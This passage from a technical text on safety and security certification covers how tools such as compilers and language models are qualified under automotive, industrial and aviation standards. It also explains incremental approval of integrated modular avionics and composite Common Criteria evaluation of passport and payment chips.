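The generator is the same in all four rows, so a vendor can't state its TCL without knowing the customer's process. A developer who later drops the second generator to save money can no longer justify TCL1. The checking tools need TCLs too. ZVEI gives a static analyser TCL3 if no other test looks for the type of error it is meant to find.

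ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of the vendor's development process, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. At TCL3, it recommends the first two more strongly for ASIL A and B, and the last two more strongly for ASIL C and D. The vendor can supply test suites and a generic analysis, but the user remains responsible for qualifying the tool. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) adds that a qualification applies only to a specific application.

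IEC 61508 sorts tools by how they can affect the product. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can end up in the running program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program and can miss a fault. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce a fault. According to AbsInt, a company that sells analysis tools and compilers, both T2 and T3 tools need a specification, and T3 tools also need evidence that they meet it. Users have to qualify each new version.

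Aviation combines the tool's use with the level of the software. DO-178C requires qualification only if a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The companion standard DO-330 then sets out the work for five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Software level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
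|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and its results justify omitting other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It checks the software, but developers omit nothing else because of it | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

### Qualifying a compiler

The usual evidence for a compiler consists of a test suite of programs with known correct results, a list of known defects and a set of restrictions. Developers use the defect list to see which constructs to avoid. The restrictions fix the compiler's version, the target processor and the options that developers may switch on.

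MTU, which makes diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power plants, used a conventional compiler for years. Kästner and colleagues report that new compiler bugs kept turning up. MTU had to assess each one, and sometimes had to change its code and review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting the version in use, MTU could either pay the supplier to check whether bugs found in later versions also existed in the old one, or qualify a newer version with a commercial test suite. It found neither option satisfactory. It also kept all optimisations switched off, because they make programs faster but are a common source of errors.

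Yang and colleagues tested how well such precautions work. Their program Csmith writes random C programs, each of which has only one correct result under the C standard. Writing such programs is difficult because the standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer, after which any result is allowed. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers printed. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which.

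In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another free compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the researchers tested, including several in routine use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The compilers had passed their usual test suites, which the researchers consider inadequate for quality control because they contain too few unusual combinations of language features.

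Switching off optimisation helped, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs still appeared. Newer versions were not always better. In a run of a million random programs, LLVM 2.3 gave wrong results for about 0.9%, version 2.4 for 7.5% and version 2.8 for 0.0002%. These rates do not predict how often a compiler will mistranslate a real product's code, which differs from random programs. But the increase from version 2.3 to 2.4 shows why a standard would require a new qualification for each version.

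### CompCert and the emergency generators

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved most of its translation steps correct. The proof guarantees that, for every source program without undefined behaviour, the assembly code CompCert produces does only what the source program allows. It therefore covers programs that nobody has written yet, whereas the seL4 developers checked the translation of one program. Such a proof is possible because C is defined precisely enough to determine, for any program, which translations are correct.

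Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found errors in the parts not covered by its correctness proof. For example, the unproved front end mistranslated a comparison involving a negative number, and CompCert's developer later extended the proof to cover such conversions. They found no errors in the optimisation steps, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslation. Regehr, who worked on the study, later noted that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

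When MTU replaced its old compiler with CompCert, it had to build an argument around the gaps in the proof. It qualified the tools for a controller that starts, stops and regulates the emergency diesel engines, under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. Kästner and colleagues describe a separate form of evidence for each stage:

- GCC prepares the source files. MTU tested this function with a suite that covers the few features its coding rules permit, and used a rule checker to keep other features out.
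- CompCert translates the C code into assembly code. The mathematical proof is the main evidence here, with a public test suite for the parts of the front end that it omits.
- GCC's tools turn the assembly code into the final program. Another tool, Valex, then compares each function in that program with CompCert's assembly code, a method called translation validation.
- The analyser Astrée looks for undefined behaviour in the source code, because the proof does not apply to a program that contains any.

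MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex, and to write some interrupt-handling code by hand in assembler because CompCert did not support the old compiler's special instructions. With CompCert, MTU could switch optimisation on. The longest possible time for one control cycle fell by 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack memory. The account comes from MTU, CompCert's researchers and AbsInt, which has a commercial interest in CompCert, but the timing figures are calculated upper bounds for an actual product.

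### Ferrocene

Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects many memory errors that C permits. Ferrous Systems qualified a version of the ordinary Rust compiler under the name Ferrocene. The first release, 23.06, was based on Rust 1.68. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene* states that the source code and full qualification documents are public. An integrator can therefore read the evidence, which is unusual among the products described so far.

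The qualification rests mainly on tests of fixed configurations. *Bringing Rust to Safety-Critical Systems in Space* (Seidel and Beier, 2024) describes a configuration as a specific compiler version, processor type, operating system and set of options. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 25.08.0* lists qualification for TCL3 at ASIL D, the most demanding combination in ISO 26262, and for class T3 under IEC 61508. The company advertised SIL 4 for the first release, but *Ferrocene 26.05.0* gives SIL 3 and offers support to customers who need SIL 4.

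A compiler usually comes with a library of ready-made functions. Parts of this library ship in the product, so they need their own evidence as components. Ferrous Systems began work on Rust's core library in 2023, and the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified a subset of it. With Ferrocene release 26.05.0, that subset has reached SIL 2 and ASIL B. A company that uses Ferrocene for power steering at ASIL D can rely on the compiler's qualification but needs further evidence for every library function its software calls.

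### Language models as development tools

Developers also use foundation models to write code and tests. Such a model is literally a development tool, so the existing grades apply to it. In the talk *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, Ramesh, a General Motors researcher who was not speaking for the company, reports that programming assistants have become commonplace there. He says his colleagues are also exploring models that turn requirements into test cases, and he suggests applying the guidelines for tool validation to such models.

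Under ISO 26262, four uses of a language model on a power steering project might receive these grades:

| Use of the language model | Check on its output | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Designs slides for a sales talk | None | TI1, so TCL1 |
| Writes steering code | Engineers test and review all of it against the requirements, without help from the model | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
| Writes tests for code by human programmers | Engineers compare every test with its requirement and look for missing tests | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 |
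| Writes steering code and its tests | An engineer confirms that the tests pass | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, takes the same approach to AI-based tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, it writes that these tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output (EASA, 2026). If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

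This makes the second and third rows attractive, because nobody has to prove anything about the model. But the tool's user still has to justify the TD1 grade. One option Ramesh describes is to "hide behind the human" by making a person fully responsible for the output, but responsibility alone does not improve detection. A reviewer who receives thousands of lines of tidy code a day may approve an error they would have caught in a shorter program. EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much and that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

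A project can measure its error detection, rather than assume it, by inserting known faults into model-written code and counting how many its reviews and tests find. The faults should include misread requirements as well as slips such as a reversed comparison.

### When one model writes both code and tests

The steering column lock discussed earlier must engage only when the car is stationary. Suppose a language model treats any speed below 1 km/h as stationary when it writes the code. The developer then asks the same model for tests, and one of them sets the speed to 0.5 km/h and checks that the lock engages. The test passes, and the tests may run every line of the code, yet the lock can engage while the car is rolling slowly down a hill. An engineer writing the tests from the requirement would probably have expected the lock to stay open at 0.5 km/h.

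Let a be the probability that the code for a requirement is wrong, and c the probability that the tests pass when it is. The share of requirements with an undetected fault is then

a × c.

Suppose the model misreads one requirement in 100. If an engineer writes the tests and they miss one in ten of these errors, one requirement in 1,000 ends up with an undetected fault. If the model writes the tests and repeats its misreading eight times out of ten, eight requirements in 1,000 do. These numbers are invented. A better model may not solve the problem, because its remaining errors may come mostly from ambiguous requirements, which it is likely to misread the same way twice. It would then misread fewer requirements, but its tests would miss a larger share of the errors.

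The Csmith study is encouraging for independent checks, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways, and most bugs are in the steps that work on those representations. They contrast this with Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment, which found many shared errors in separately written versions of a program. Two sessions with the same language model are even less independent than those versions, because the same weights produce both answers. A model from another provider may make different mistakes, but a developer would have to measure how often the two models err in the same way before counting it as a second code generator in ZVEI's sense.

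Tools that work on other principles can still catch some errors. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a conventional static analyser to check checksum code from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, against the MISRA C++ coding rules. Such an analyser works the same way whoever wrote the code, but it has no rule defining "stationary" for a steering lock.

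*Generating Automotive Code* (2025) starts from a specification that defines each algorithm's preconditions and postconditions mathematically. For the lock, a postcondition could be that the output is "locked" only if the speed is exactly zero. A separate tool could then check the code against it. But if the language model also writes the postcondition, the postcondition can contain the misreading.

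### Qualifying the model itself

A developer who wants to rely on a model's output without checking it would have to qualify the model by one of the four methods in ISO 26262. Experience from earlier use would have to meet the conditions for proven-in-use arguments, including the same version and a representative usage profile. An audit of the provider's development process, or development under a safety standard, would have to cover the training data as well as the programming because, as EASA notes, a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from either its data or its learning process.

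Validating a code-generating model by testing is difficult because it lacks a specification. A compiler's testers can look up in the C standard what a program should do, but there is no equivalent for "write the code for this requirement". Tietz and colleagues also regard determinism, the same output for the same input, as a prerequisite for qualification. A provider could achieve this by freezing the model and removing all randomness from its choice of words. Even then, a slightly reworded request might produce different code, so a successful test with one wording would be weak evidence that another wording would work.

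Ramesh also suggests verifying each output when the model produces it. He argues that checking a result is easier than creating it, and proposes an independent verifier that combines neural networks with formal logic. MTU did something similar with Valex, which made it possible to rely on GCC's unproved tools because it could compare the final program with CompCert's assembly code. A verifier for model-written code would need a comparably exact statement of each requirement.

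Standards bodies are still working on rules for AI tools. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop, lists a draft standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026. Ramesh reports plans to extend ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, to AI-based tools. The draft of Part 8 for the third edition of ISO 26262 still covers confidence in software tools (ISO, 2026), but its public summary has no separate entry for AI-based tools.

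## Step-by-step acceptance of shared aircraft computers

Aircraft makers have a procedure for accumulating evidence about separately built parts until it supports approving the whole aircraft. The procedure applies to functions that share a computer, the case for which Rushby defended separate certification.

On older aircraft, each function usually had its own box of electronics, an arrangement engineers call *federated*. In *integrated modular avionics* (IMA), one computing platform hosts the software for several functions, which saves weight and power. Different companies may supply the platform and each application. According to FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), a system counts as IMA because of its architecture, whatever functions it performs. An IMA system may drive cockpit displays, run fly-by-wire controls,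 or manage electrical power.

Sharing a computer creates risks that separate boxes did not have. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) warns that a single fault can disable several functions or spread from one to another, and that identical computers can share a design error. Applications that passed their tests separately may also behave unexpectedly when run together. EASA wants functions on a shared platform to be as well isolated as they would be in separate boxes.

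### A schedule for three applications

*Partitioning* separates applications so that they can interact only as the designers intended. ARINC 653, a standard interface between avionics applications and their operating system, describes the usual method. Each application runs in a partition with its own memory and fixed time windows on the processor. Military Embedded Systems' *From legacy to leading edge* (2026) also describes using partitions to keep classified mission software apart from open navigation software on the same hardware.

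The integrator writes the windows into a table. The following invented schedule repeats every 40 milliseconds:

| Time | Application | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 ms | Flight display | A |
| 10–16 ms | Fuel control | B |
| 16–20 ms | Unused | – |
| 20–30 ms | Flight display | A |
| 30–40 ms | Maintenance log | D |

If the maintenance log gets stuck in a loop at 33 milliseconds, a timer interrupts it at 40 milliseconds and the flight display starts on time. The fixed windows also protect the less critical applications. Under the priority scheduling described earlier for the syringe pump, a stuck high-priority program could prevent all lower-priority programs from running. With fixed windows, a stuck flight display is still interrupted at 10 milliseconds, and fuel control runs as usual.

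Memory protection works as it does in the syringe pump, and the platform's health monitoring can restart the faulty application.

Partitioning does not check whether intended messages are correct. If fuel control sends the wrong quantity to the flight display, the pilots see the wrong quantity. If the processor fails, all three applications stop, so designers put copies of critical functions on other computers. Copies do not protect against a design error they share, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

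Fixed windows can also make an application respond too slowly. Suppose fuel control reads its sensors at the start of its window and needs 5 milliseconds to calculate a command. If a sensor value changes just after 10 milliseconds, fuel control reads it at 50 and responds at 55, a delay of 45 milliseconds. If the aircraft needs a response within 30 milliseconds, this schedule is unsafe, even though every application works correctly. The integrator could add a second window from 30 to 36 milliseconds. This would cut the longest delay to 20 + 5 = 25 milliseconds but leave the log with less time.

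### The six tasks of DO-297

The main guidance is DO-297, published in 2005 by the American standards organisation RTCA. Experience with early IMA designs for the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 helped shape it. Its European equivalent is ED-124, which EUROCAE's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007) presents as a way to accumulate design assurance in steps. The two documents divide the work into six tasks:

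| Task | Usually done by | Main evidence | Credit for later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept a module or platform | Platform supplier | Reviews and tests of the hardware and operating software; a user manual | Application suppliers can rely on the documented services |
| 2. Accept an application | Application supplier | Tests of the application; its timing and resource needs | The integrator need not repeat all the application's tests |
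| 3. Accept the IMA system | System integrator | Checks that all the applications fit together; the configuration | The aircraft maker can treat the system much like ordinary equipment |
| 4. Integrate it on the aircraft | Aircraft maker | Tests with the aircraft's own equipment, on the ground and in flight | Supports approval of the aircraft |
| 5. Change a part | Supplier of the part, with the integrator | An analysis of what the change affects; repeated tests | Unaffected parts keep their evidence |
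| 6. Reuse a part | The new project, with the supplier's data | The earlier evidence; reasons why it applies to the new system | The new project can omit some work |

EASA lets companies move objectives between tasks if their plan still covers every objective, and a single company may take all the roles.

In the example, the platform supplier shows in Task 1 that partitions start and stop on time and cannot overwrite each other. The fuel control supplier shows in Task 2 that its application calculates correctly and never needs more than 5 milliseconds per run. In Task 3, the integrator checks that the 6-millisecond window is long enough, that the delays are acceptable and that the platform uses the intended schedule. The aircraft maker connects the system to real pumps and valves in Task 4. EASA finds that this task differs little from the same work on a federated aircraft.

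Suppose a new version of fuel control needs 7 milliseconds. In Task 5, the integrator can move the end of fuel control's window from 16 to 18 milliseconds because that time was unused. The flight display and the log keep their windows, so the evidence about their timing still holds. Without spare time, the integrator would have to shorten another application's window and check that application again.

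DO-297 uses the word *composability* for the property that makes this possible: adding an application does not invalidate anything that engineers have already verified about the others. A simple count shows the possible saving. If a team adds n applications one at a time and retests all of them after each addition, it carries out

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

application tests. For ten applications, that is 55. On a composable platform, the team tests each application once, for a total of ten, and then has to check only how they fit together.

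The saving is smaller if applications exchange data. For instance, if fuel control started reporting fuel quantity in different units, the flight display would have to be retested, even with perfect partitioning. EASA therefore describes applications as independent except for such functional coupling.

### The usage domain

The evidence from Task 1 holds only within the platform's *usage domain*. EASA defines this as an exhaustive list of the conditions users must respect for the module to keep its stated characteristics. The list includes configuration settings and rules for use. In the earlier contract notation, the usage domain is A.

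The word "exhaustive" puts a heavy burden on the supplier. An integrator who follows every stated condition is entitled to expect the guaranteed behaviour, so the guarantee is wrong if the supplier forgot a condition.

Engineers check the usage domain twice, in Task 2 for each application and in Task 3 for the whole set. The second check is necessary because applications that fit separately may not fit together. For example, if a network can carry 100 messages per cycle, three applications that each send up to 40 are individually within the limit but may send 120 in total.

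The usage domain also includes physical conditions. FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, an undated draft revision of the 2013 circular, explains that a module's manual states the conditions engineers have qualified it for, such as temperature, vibration and lightning. When the module goes into a cabinet with others, engineers compare those conditions with the ones inside the cabinet. A module qualified for 55 °C may need more tests if its neighbours heat it to 60 °C, even when the air outside the cabinet is much cooler.

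DO-297 calls for validating each level of requirements before the level below. Read strictly, this would mean starting with the aircraft and working down to the platform, so nobody could develop a platform from assumptions about its intended use. EASA rejects the strict reading for that reason. It also accepts a bottom-up approach, in which the integrator shows that the system follows the platform's rules and that those rules meet the system's requirements. Car suppliers use essentially the same method for a safety element out of context.

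### Acceptance is not approval

The FAA recognises DO-297 in its guidance document AC 20-170, and EASA does so in AMC 20-170. Neither document is mandatory, and companies may propose other methods.

The FAA distinguishes acceptance from approval. Acceptance means that the agency acknowledges, typically in a letter or a stamped data sheet, that a module, application or system meets its defined requirements. The purpose of acceptance is to earn credit for a future project. To get approval for installation, an applicant must show that the system meets the regulations for a particular aircraft or engine. This follows from DO-297's definition of a component as something that does not provide an aircraft function by itself.

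EASA describes three ways to take credit for earlier work:

- **Within one project**, the applicant reviews each finished part and relies on the results in later steps. It remains fully responsible for showing compliance.
- **From an earlier project**, the applicant reuses a part and its evidence. EASA may agree to fewer reviews, but the applicant has to show that the evidence fits the new aircraft.
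- **From a European technical standard order authorisation**, the applicant receives formal credit for work that EASA has already accepted. The authorisation holder is responsible for the part it covers, and the applicant for the remaining integration and installation.

These authorisations are independent of any aircraft, according to EASA's *Integrated modular avionics*. One type covers a platform and gives credit for Task 1. Another covers a platform with applications. If this combined product is "closed" to additions, the applicant can claim credit for Tasks 1 to 3. If it is "open" and the applicant adds an application, the platform and the unaffected applications keep their credit, but the new application and the integration need fresh work.

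EASA warns that authorised equipment may still not be technically adequate for the system it is to be installed in. The applicant must show that each component suits its function, stays within its limits and connects correctly to the rest of the system. EASA also has no procedure for transferring formal credit from one aircraft's certificate to another's. An applicant can reuse the evidence, but must present it as part of a new demonstration.

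### Letters for reusable software

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, December 2004) offers another form of credit. It lets a developer seek acceptance of a software component that may be only part of an aircraft system's software. The circular has separate sections on the data the developer must supply, the component's first use and its later uses.

One of the first components was a program that digitises and compresses speech for aircraft radios. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that three companies, Rockwell Collins, Honeywell and Avidyne, used it in prototype radios for an FAA programme. The FAA accepted it at Level C. Rockwell Collins then reused it in a new radio, which was certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800 in October 2004. The approval on the aircraft was therefore for the radio containing the accepted component.

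The operating system LynxOS-178 also has an acceptance letter, according to Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA*. Its supplier expected the letter to reduce the time and cost of developing avionics. Such letters seem to have been rare in the early years. Jeppesen (2009), which supplies electronic navigation charts, described the letter for its chart software as only the second the FAA had issued, though that count seems to conflict with the other two examples.

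EASA does not issue these acceptance letters. Its certificates apply to an aircraft, a change to an aircraft, or equipment with an authorisation, and its guidance calls acceptance letters for software "not feasible" in the European system. A supplier with an FAA letter can still give its test results to a European customer, but the customer cannot claim formal credit for the letter. The FAA may come to rely less on letters for IMA. Its draft revision omits the chapter on acceptance letters for IMA components and, like EASA's guidance, offers formal credit through equipment authorisations.

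### Interference between processor cores

*Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (Matthews and VanderLeest, 2021) points out that DO-297 was written before avionics makers introduced multicore processors. These processors have several cores, which can run programs at the same time. With a single core, the schedule in the example ensures that only one application uses the memory at any moment. With two cores, fuel control may have to wait for its data while an application on the other core reads or writes a large file. The second application can delay fuel control without touching its memory area, because both send their requests through the same hardware.

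Let c be the time an application spends calculating, m the time it spends on memory access when it runs alone, and s the factor by which other cores slow that access. The total time is then

t = c + ms.

Suppose fuel control's 5 milliseconds consist of 3 milliseconds of calculation and 2 of memory access. If applications on other cores make memory access take three times as long, fuel control needs 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 milliseconds and overruns its 6-millisecond window. If the platform limits the other cores' memory traffic so that memory access takes at most 1.4 times as long, fuel control needs at most 3 + 2 × 1.4 = 5.8 milliseconds and still fits.

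Without such a limit, the supplier's measurement from Task 2 no longer shows whether the application fits, because that depends on which applications run on the other cores, and the supplier may not know them. A later change to one of those applications could also slow fuel control, even if fuel control's own window and code stayed the same. This undermines the composability that the credit depends on.

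EASA at first handled multicore processors with a generic review item for individual projects, and then planned joint guidance with the FAA (Defense Daily's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year*). The agencies issued this as AMC 20-193 in Europe in 2022 and AC 20-193 in the United States in 2024. Applicants have to identify how applications can interfere with each other through shared hardware and show how they prevent or limit that interference. If the platform provides robust partitioning across its cores, applicants may verify applications separately. Otherwise, they have to test any software with unresolved interference together with all the other software in the final configuration.

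The guidance states what applicants must achieve but lets them choose much of the method. EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) defines some ways to organise the software. In one, each core has its own operating system and a fixed set of tasks. In another, all cores share an operating system, but each task stays on the same core. Both arrangements make it easier to know which programs run at the same time, but the cores may still compete for memory.

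Engineers can measure the effect with interference generators, programs that deliberately load the shared hardware while the application under test runs on another core. Rapita Systems (2020), a company that sells verification tools, presents this method as a way to extend step-by-step assurance to multicore systems. In the example, the fuel control supplier could use a generator in place of the unknown applications and publish the longest time it measured. The result is useful only if the generator causes at least as much delay as the real applications will. If the engineers overlook a shared part of the chip, the generator may not load it, and the measured time will be too short.

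### What integration still costs

An FAA handbook describes integrating software on federated systems as a fairly simple matter of compiling it and loading it into its box. On a shared platform, the companies involved have to make commitments to each other about resources, changes and faults.

Suppose, for example, that the platform supplier finds a defect that occasionally makes a message arrive one cycle late. The maintenance log can tolerate the delay, but the flight display may not. The FAA expects applicants to assess such a defect for every function that uses the affected service, put any workaround in the manual, and make sure the application suppliers apply it. If each function had its own computer, a similar defect would usually concern only one supplier.

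The configuration also needs its own evidence. EASA treats configuration data like software and assigns it the same level as the component that uses it. The schedule in the example therefore needs Level A evidence, because an error in it could stop the flight display. The aviation rules for development tools also apply to any tool that generates the schedule.

Some programmes get little benefit from modular design. Military Embedded Systems' *From concept to capability to compliance* (2026) reports that American military avionics projects frequently have to recertify a full system after a minor change to one module, and that certification takes years while new technology arrives within months. It also describes suppliers who publish incomplete interface documents or keep control of the software between the platform and the applications. The article is a trade-press analysis without figures,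 and military projects have their own approval authorities, so it does not show how often civil applicants face the same problem. But incomplete interface documents would cause trouble in any IMA project, because an integrator cannot check an application against conditions the platform supplier has not disclosed.

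## Security certificates that build on one another

Aircraft certification deals mostly with accidental faults, but a chip in a passport or payment card must also withstand attackers who may possess it for years. The main international standard for evaluating products against such attackers is Common Criteria, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, developers contract an accredited laboratory to test their product, and member countries recognise each other's certificates. A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

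### What the laboratory evaluates

The *target of evaluation* is whatever the developer submits. Under Common Criteria (2022), it can be a complete product or only a part, such as the cryptographic circuit on a chip, but nobody may present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

The developer describes the target and its surroundings in a document called the *security target*. For a syringe pump connected to a hospital network, it might contain:

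- **Asset:** the dose setting.
- **Threat:** someone on the network changes the dose.
- **Assumption:** only hospital staff can reach the pump's service socket.
- **Objective for the pump:** it accepts a new dose only with a valid digital signature.
- **Objective for the environment:** the hospital keeps its signing keys secret.

The laboratory tests whether the pump checks signatures. It doesn't test whether the hospital guards its keys, and it treats the assumption about the socket as true. Common Criteria gives several reasons for leaving the surroundings out: the method is better suited to developing IT products than to running a hospital, checking everything could cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered some of the protection. Developers may make assumptions only about the surroundings, not about how the target itself behaves.

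Both sets of objectives have to hold, as with a supplier's guarantees and assumptions in safety engineering. If the hospital leaves its keys on a shared drive, the certificate is still accurate but no longer protects the patient.

A certificate also states an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the target, so a product with few security functions can have a higher level than one with many.

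### A profile for chips that do not exist yet

A *protection profile* is a security target for a class of products. It states the threats, assumptions and requirements once, and developers can later design products to match. *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, 2025) covers the chips in passports, payment cards and login tokens. It updates a 2014 profile, and *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (Eurosmart, 2026) reports that BSI has certified the new version.

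The threats it requires such a chip to resist include *inherent information leakage*, in which an attacker learns a secret from signals the chip gives off in normal use, such as small changes in its power consumption or calculation time. They also include *physical probing*, in which the attacker opens the chip and measures signals inside it.

Two assumptions cover what the chip maker can't control:

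- After the chip leaves its maker, the companies that package it and load personal data protect it from theft, copying and tampering until the holder receives it.
- The software on the chip treats secrets, especially cryptographic keys, as its application requires.

The second assumption allows the application to remain unknown. The laboratory evaluates the chip for the profile's "generalized application context". The chip may be unable to distinguish a secret key from a public name, so it has to protect everything in its protected memory. But it can't stop malicious software from disclosing a key.

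The profile avoids some assumptions that a car chip's safety manual would make, such as that the supply voltage stays within a stated range. A passport chip gets its power from the reader, and an attacker can build a reader. The profile therefore requires the chip either to keep working correctly under abnormal conditions or to detect them and enter a secure state, for example by resetting itself. It also makes no assumption about the plastic or other packaging around the chip, although removing it takes an attacker extra work.

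### Rating the attacker

An attacker with enough time and equipment could probably break any chip. Evaluators therefore rate each attack by its *attack potential*, a score for the time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to the product that the attack needs. The levels are basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high, and the chip profile requires resistance to attackers at the high level.

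The following points are invented. Suppose that a chip counts as resistant to high-level attackers if every successful attack scores at least 30:

| Factor | Measuring power consumption | Probing internal wires |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 7 |
| Skill | 5 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 6 |
| Access to chips | 2 | 5 |
| Equipment | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 34 |

The chip fails because of the first attack. Its designers then mix random values into each calculation, so that the power consumption reveals less about the key. An attacker now needs many more measurements and better statistics, and the score rises to 32. If s₁ to sₖ are the scores of the attacks that evaluators have considered, the chip's resistance is

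R = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ).

R is now 32, so the chip passes. If researchers later publish a method that scores 24, R falls to 24 although the chip hasn't changed. An attack that nobody has thought of has no score, so R can be too high from the start.

The scale makes it possible to state a limit without knowing the application. If a chip is rated to resist attackers up to a certain level, a bank and a passport office can each decide whether their own attackers are likely to exceed it.

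### From chip to passport

In *composite evaluation*, a laboratory evaluates a product that includes an already certified component and reuses the earlier results, much as aircraft makers take credit for an accepted computing platform. A passport usually has three layers, which different companies may develop: the chip, a card operating system and the passport application. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable list of certificates, includes the passport application CombICAO, which runs on the card platform ID-One Cosmo.

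The laboratory that evaluated the chip writes a full technical report, which usually contains trade secrets. From this it prepares a shorter *report for composite evaluation*, which passes to the evaluator of the next layer. Common Criteria specifies its contents:

- the exact version and configuration of the chip, with a way to check the settings;
- an outline of the design and its security mechanisms;
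- the development and production sites, with the dates of their latest audits;
- the attacks considered, the penetration tests performed and the results, in enough detail for the next evaluator to repeat attacks that the software must help to prevent;
- the weaknesses that remain unless the software follows a particular instruction.

The developer of the operating system doesn't receive this report. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), a set of rules from the European certification bodies, specifies who gets what:

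| Document or item from the chip's evaluation | Operating system developer | Next evaluator | Next certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certification report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report for composite evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special chip samples for testing, on request | No | Yes | No |

One reason to restrict the report is that its description of attacks and partial defences would help an attacker. The operating system developer then depends on the user guidance for everything it has to do, so the chip's evaluator must make sure that every recommendation on secure use in the restricted report also appears as a requirement in the guidance.

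Suppose a flash of light can make the chip skip an instruction. The guidance might require the software to check twice whether a reader may see the fingerprints, so that skipping one check would not expose them. The developer has to show that the code does this. A developer who departs from the guidance must explain why the product is still secure, as Microchip requires for unmet assumptions of use.

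The next evaluator doesn't repeat the review of the chip's circuits or the audit of its factory. The work concentrates on the combination:

1. compare the two security targets for conflicts;
2. check that the software follows the chip's guidance;
3. check that the integrator combined the right versions and that the parts were protected in transit;
4. run functional tests on the finished combination;
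5. look for vulnerabilities in the combination and carry out penetration tests.

The first two steps lead a laboratory to check an assumption made in the chip's evaluation. The chip profile assumed that software would handle keys properly, and the evaluator of the operating system examines whether it does. Under safety standards, the integrator makes the corresponding check, sometimes without an outside assessor.

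When the passport application is added, the chip and operating system together become the certified component, and the process repeats. If the application also uses the chip directly, its evaluator needs the chip's own report. The resulting certificate covers the whole product.

Several rules limit what can be claimed for the upper layers. The chip's assurance level must normally be at least as high as the one claimed for the passport. The evaluated software may not rely on chip functions that the chip's evaluation did not cover. A payment card may carry an unevaluated application, such as a bus ticket, but the evaluator must establish that it cannot interfere with the payment application. For payment cards, GlobalPlatform's *Composition Model* allows reuse of certificates from both Common Criteria and EMVCo, the payment industry's own scheme.

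### When old results expire

Attack methods improve, so a report on penetration tests goes out of date even if the chip stays the same. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules, evaluators can reuse a report in a composite evaluation for at most 18 months. When several products build on one another, the oldest report determines when that period ends.

Suppose the chip's report dates from January 2026 and the operating system's from October 2026. The evaluator of the passport application must submit the results of its own vulnerability analysis by July 2027, because the newer report doesn't extend the deadline to April 2028. A major new attack can force an earlier reassessment. For smart cards, the shared documents that certification bodies maintain on attack methods and ratings can also trigger one. The reassessment concentrates on vulnerabilities and penetration tests, so the laboratory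 doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation.

The 18-month limit applies to new uses of a report. Certificates last longer. One for CombICAO, issued on 1 June 2026, runs until June 2031. Many countries issue passports for ten years, so a passport can remain in use long after anyone last tested its chip against current attacks.

### CC:2022 and the European scheme

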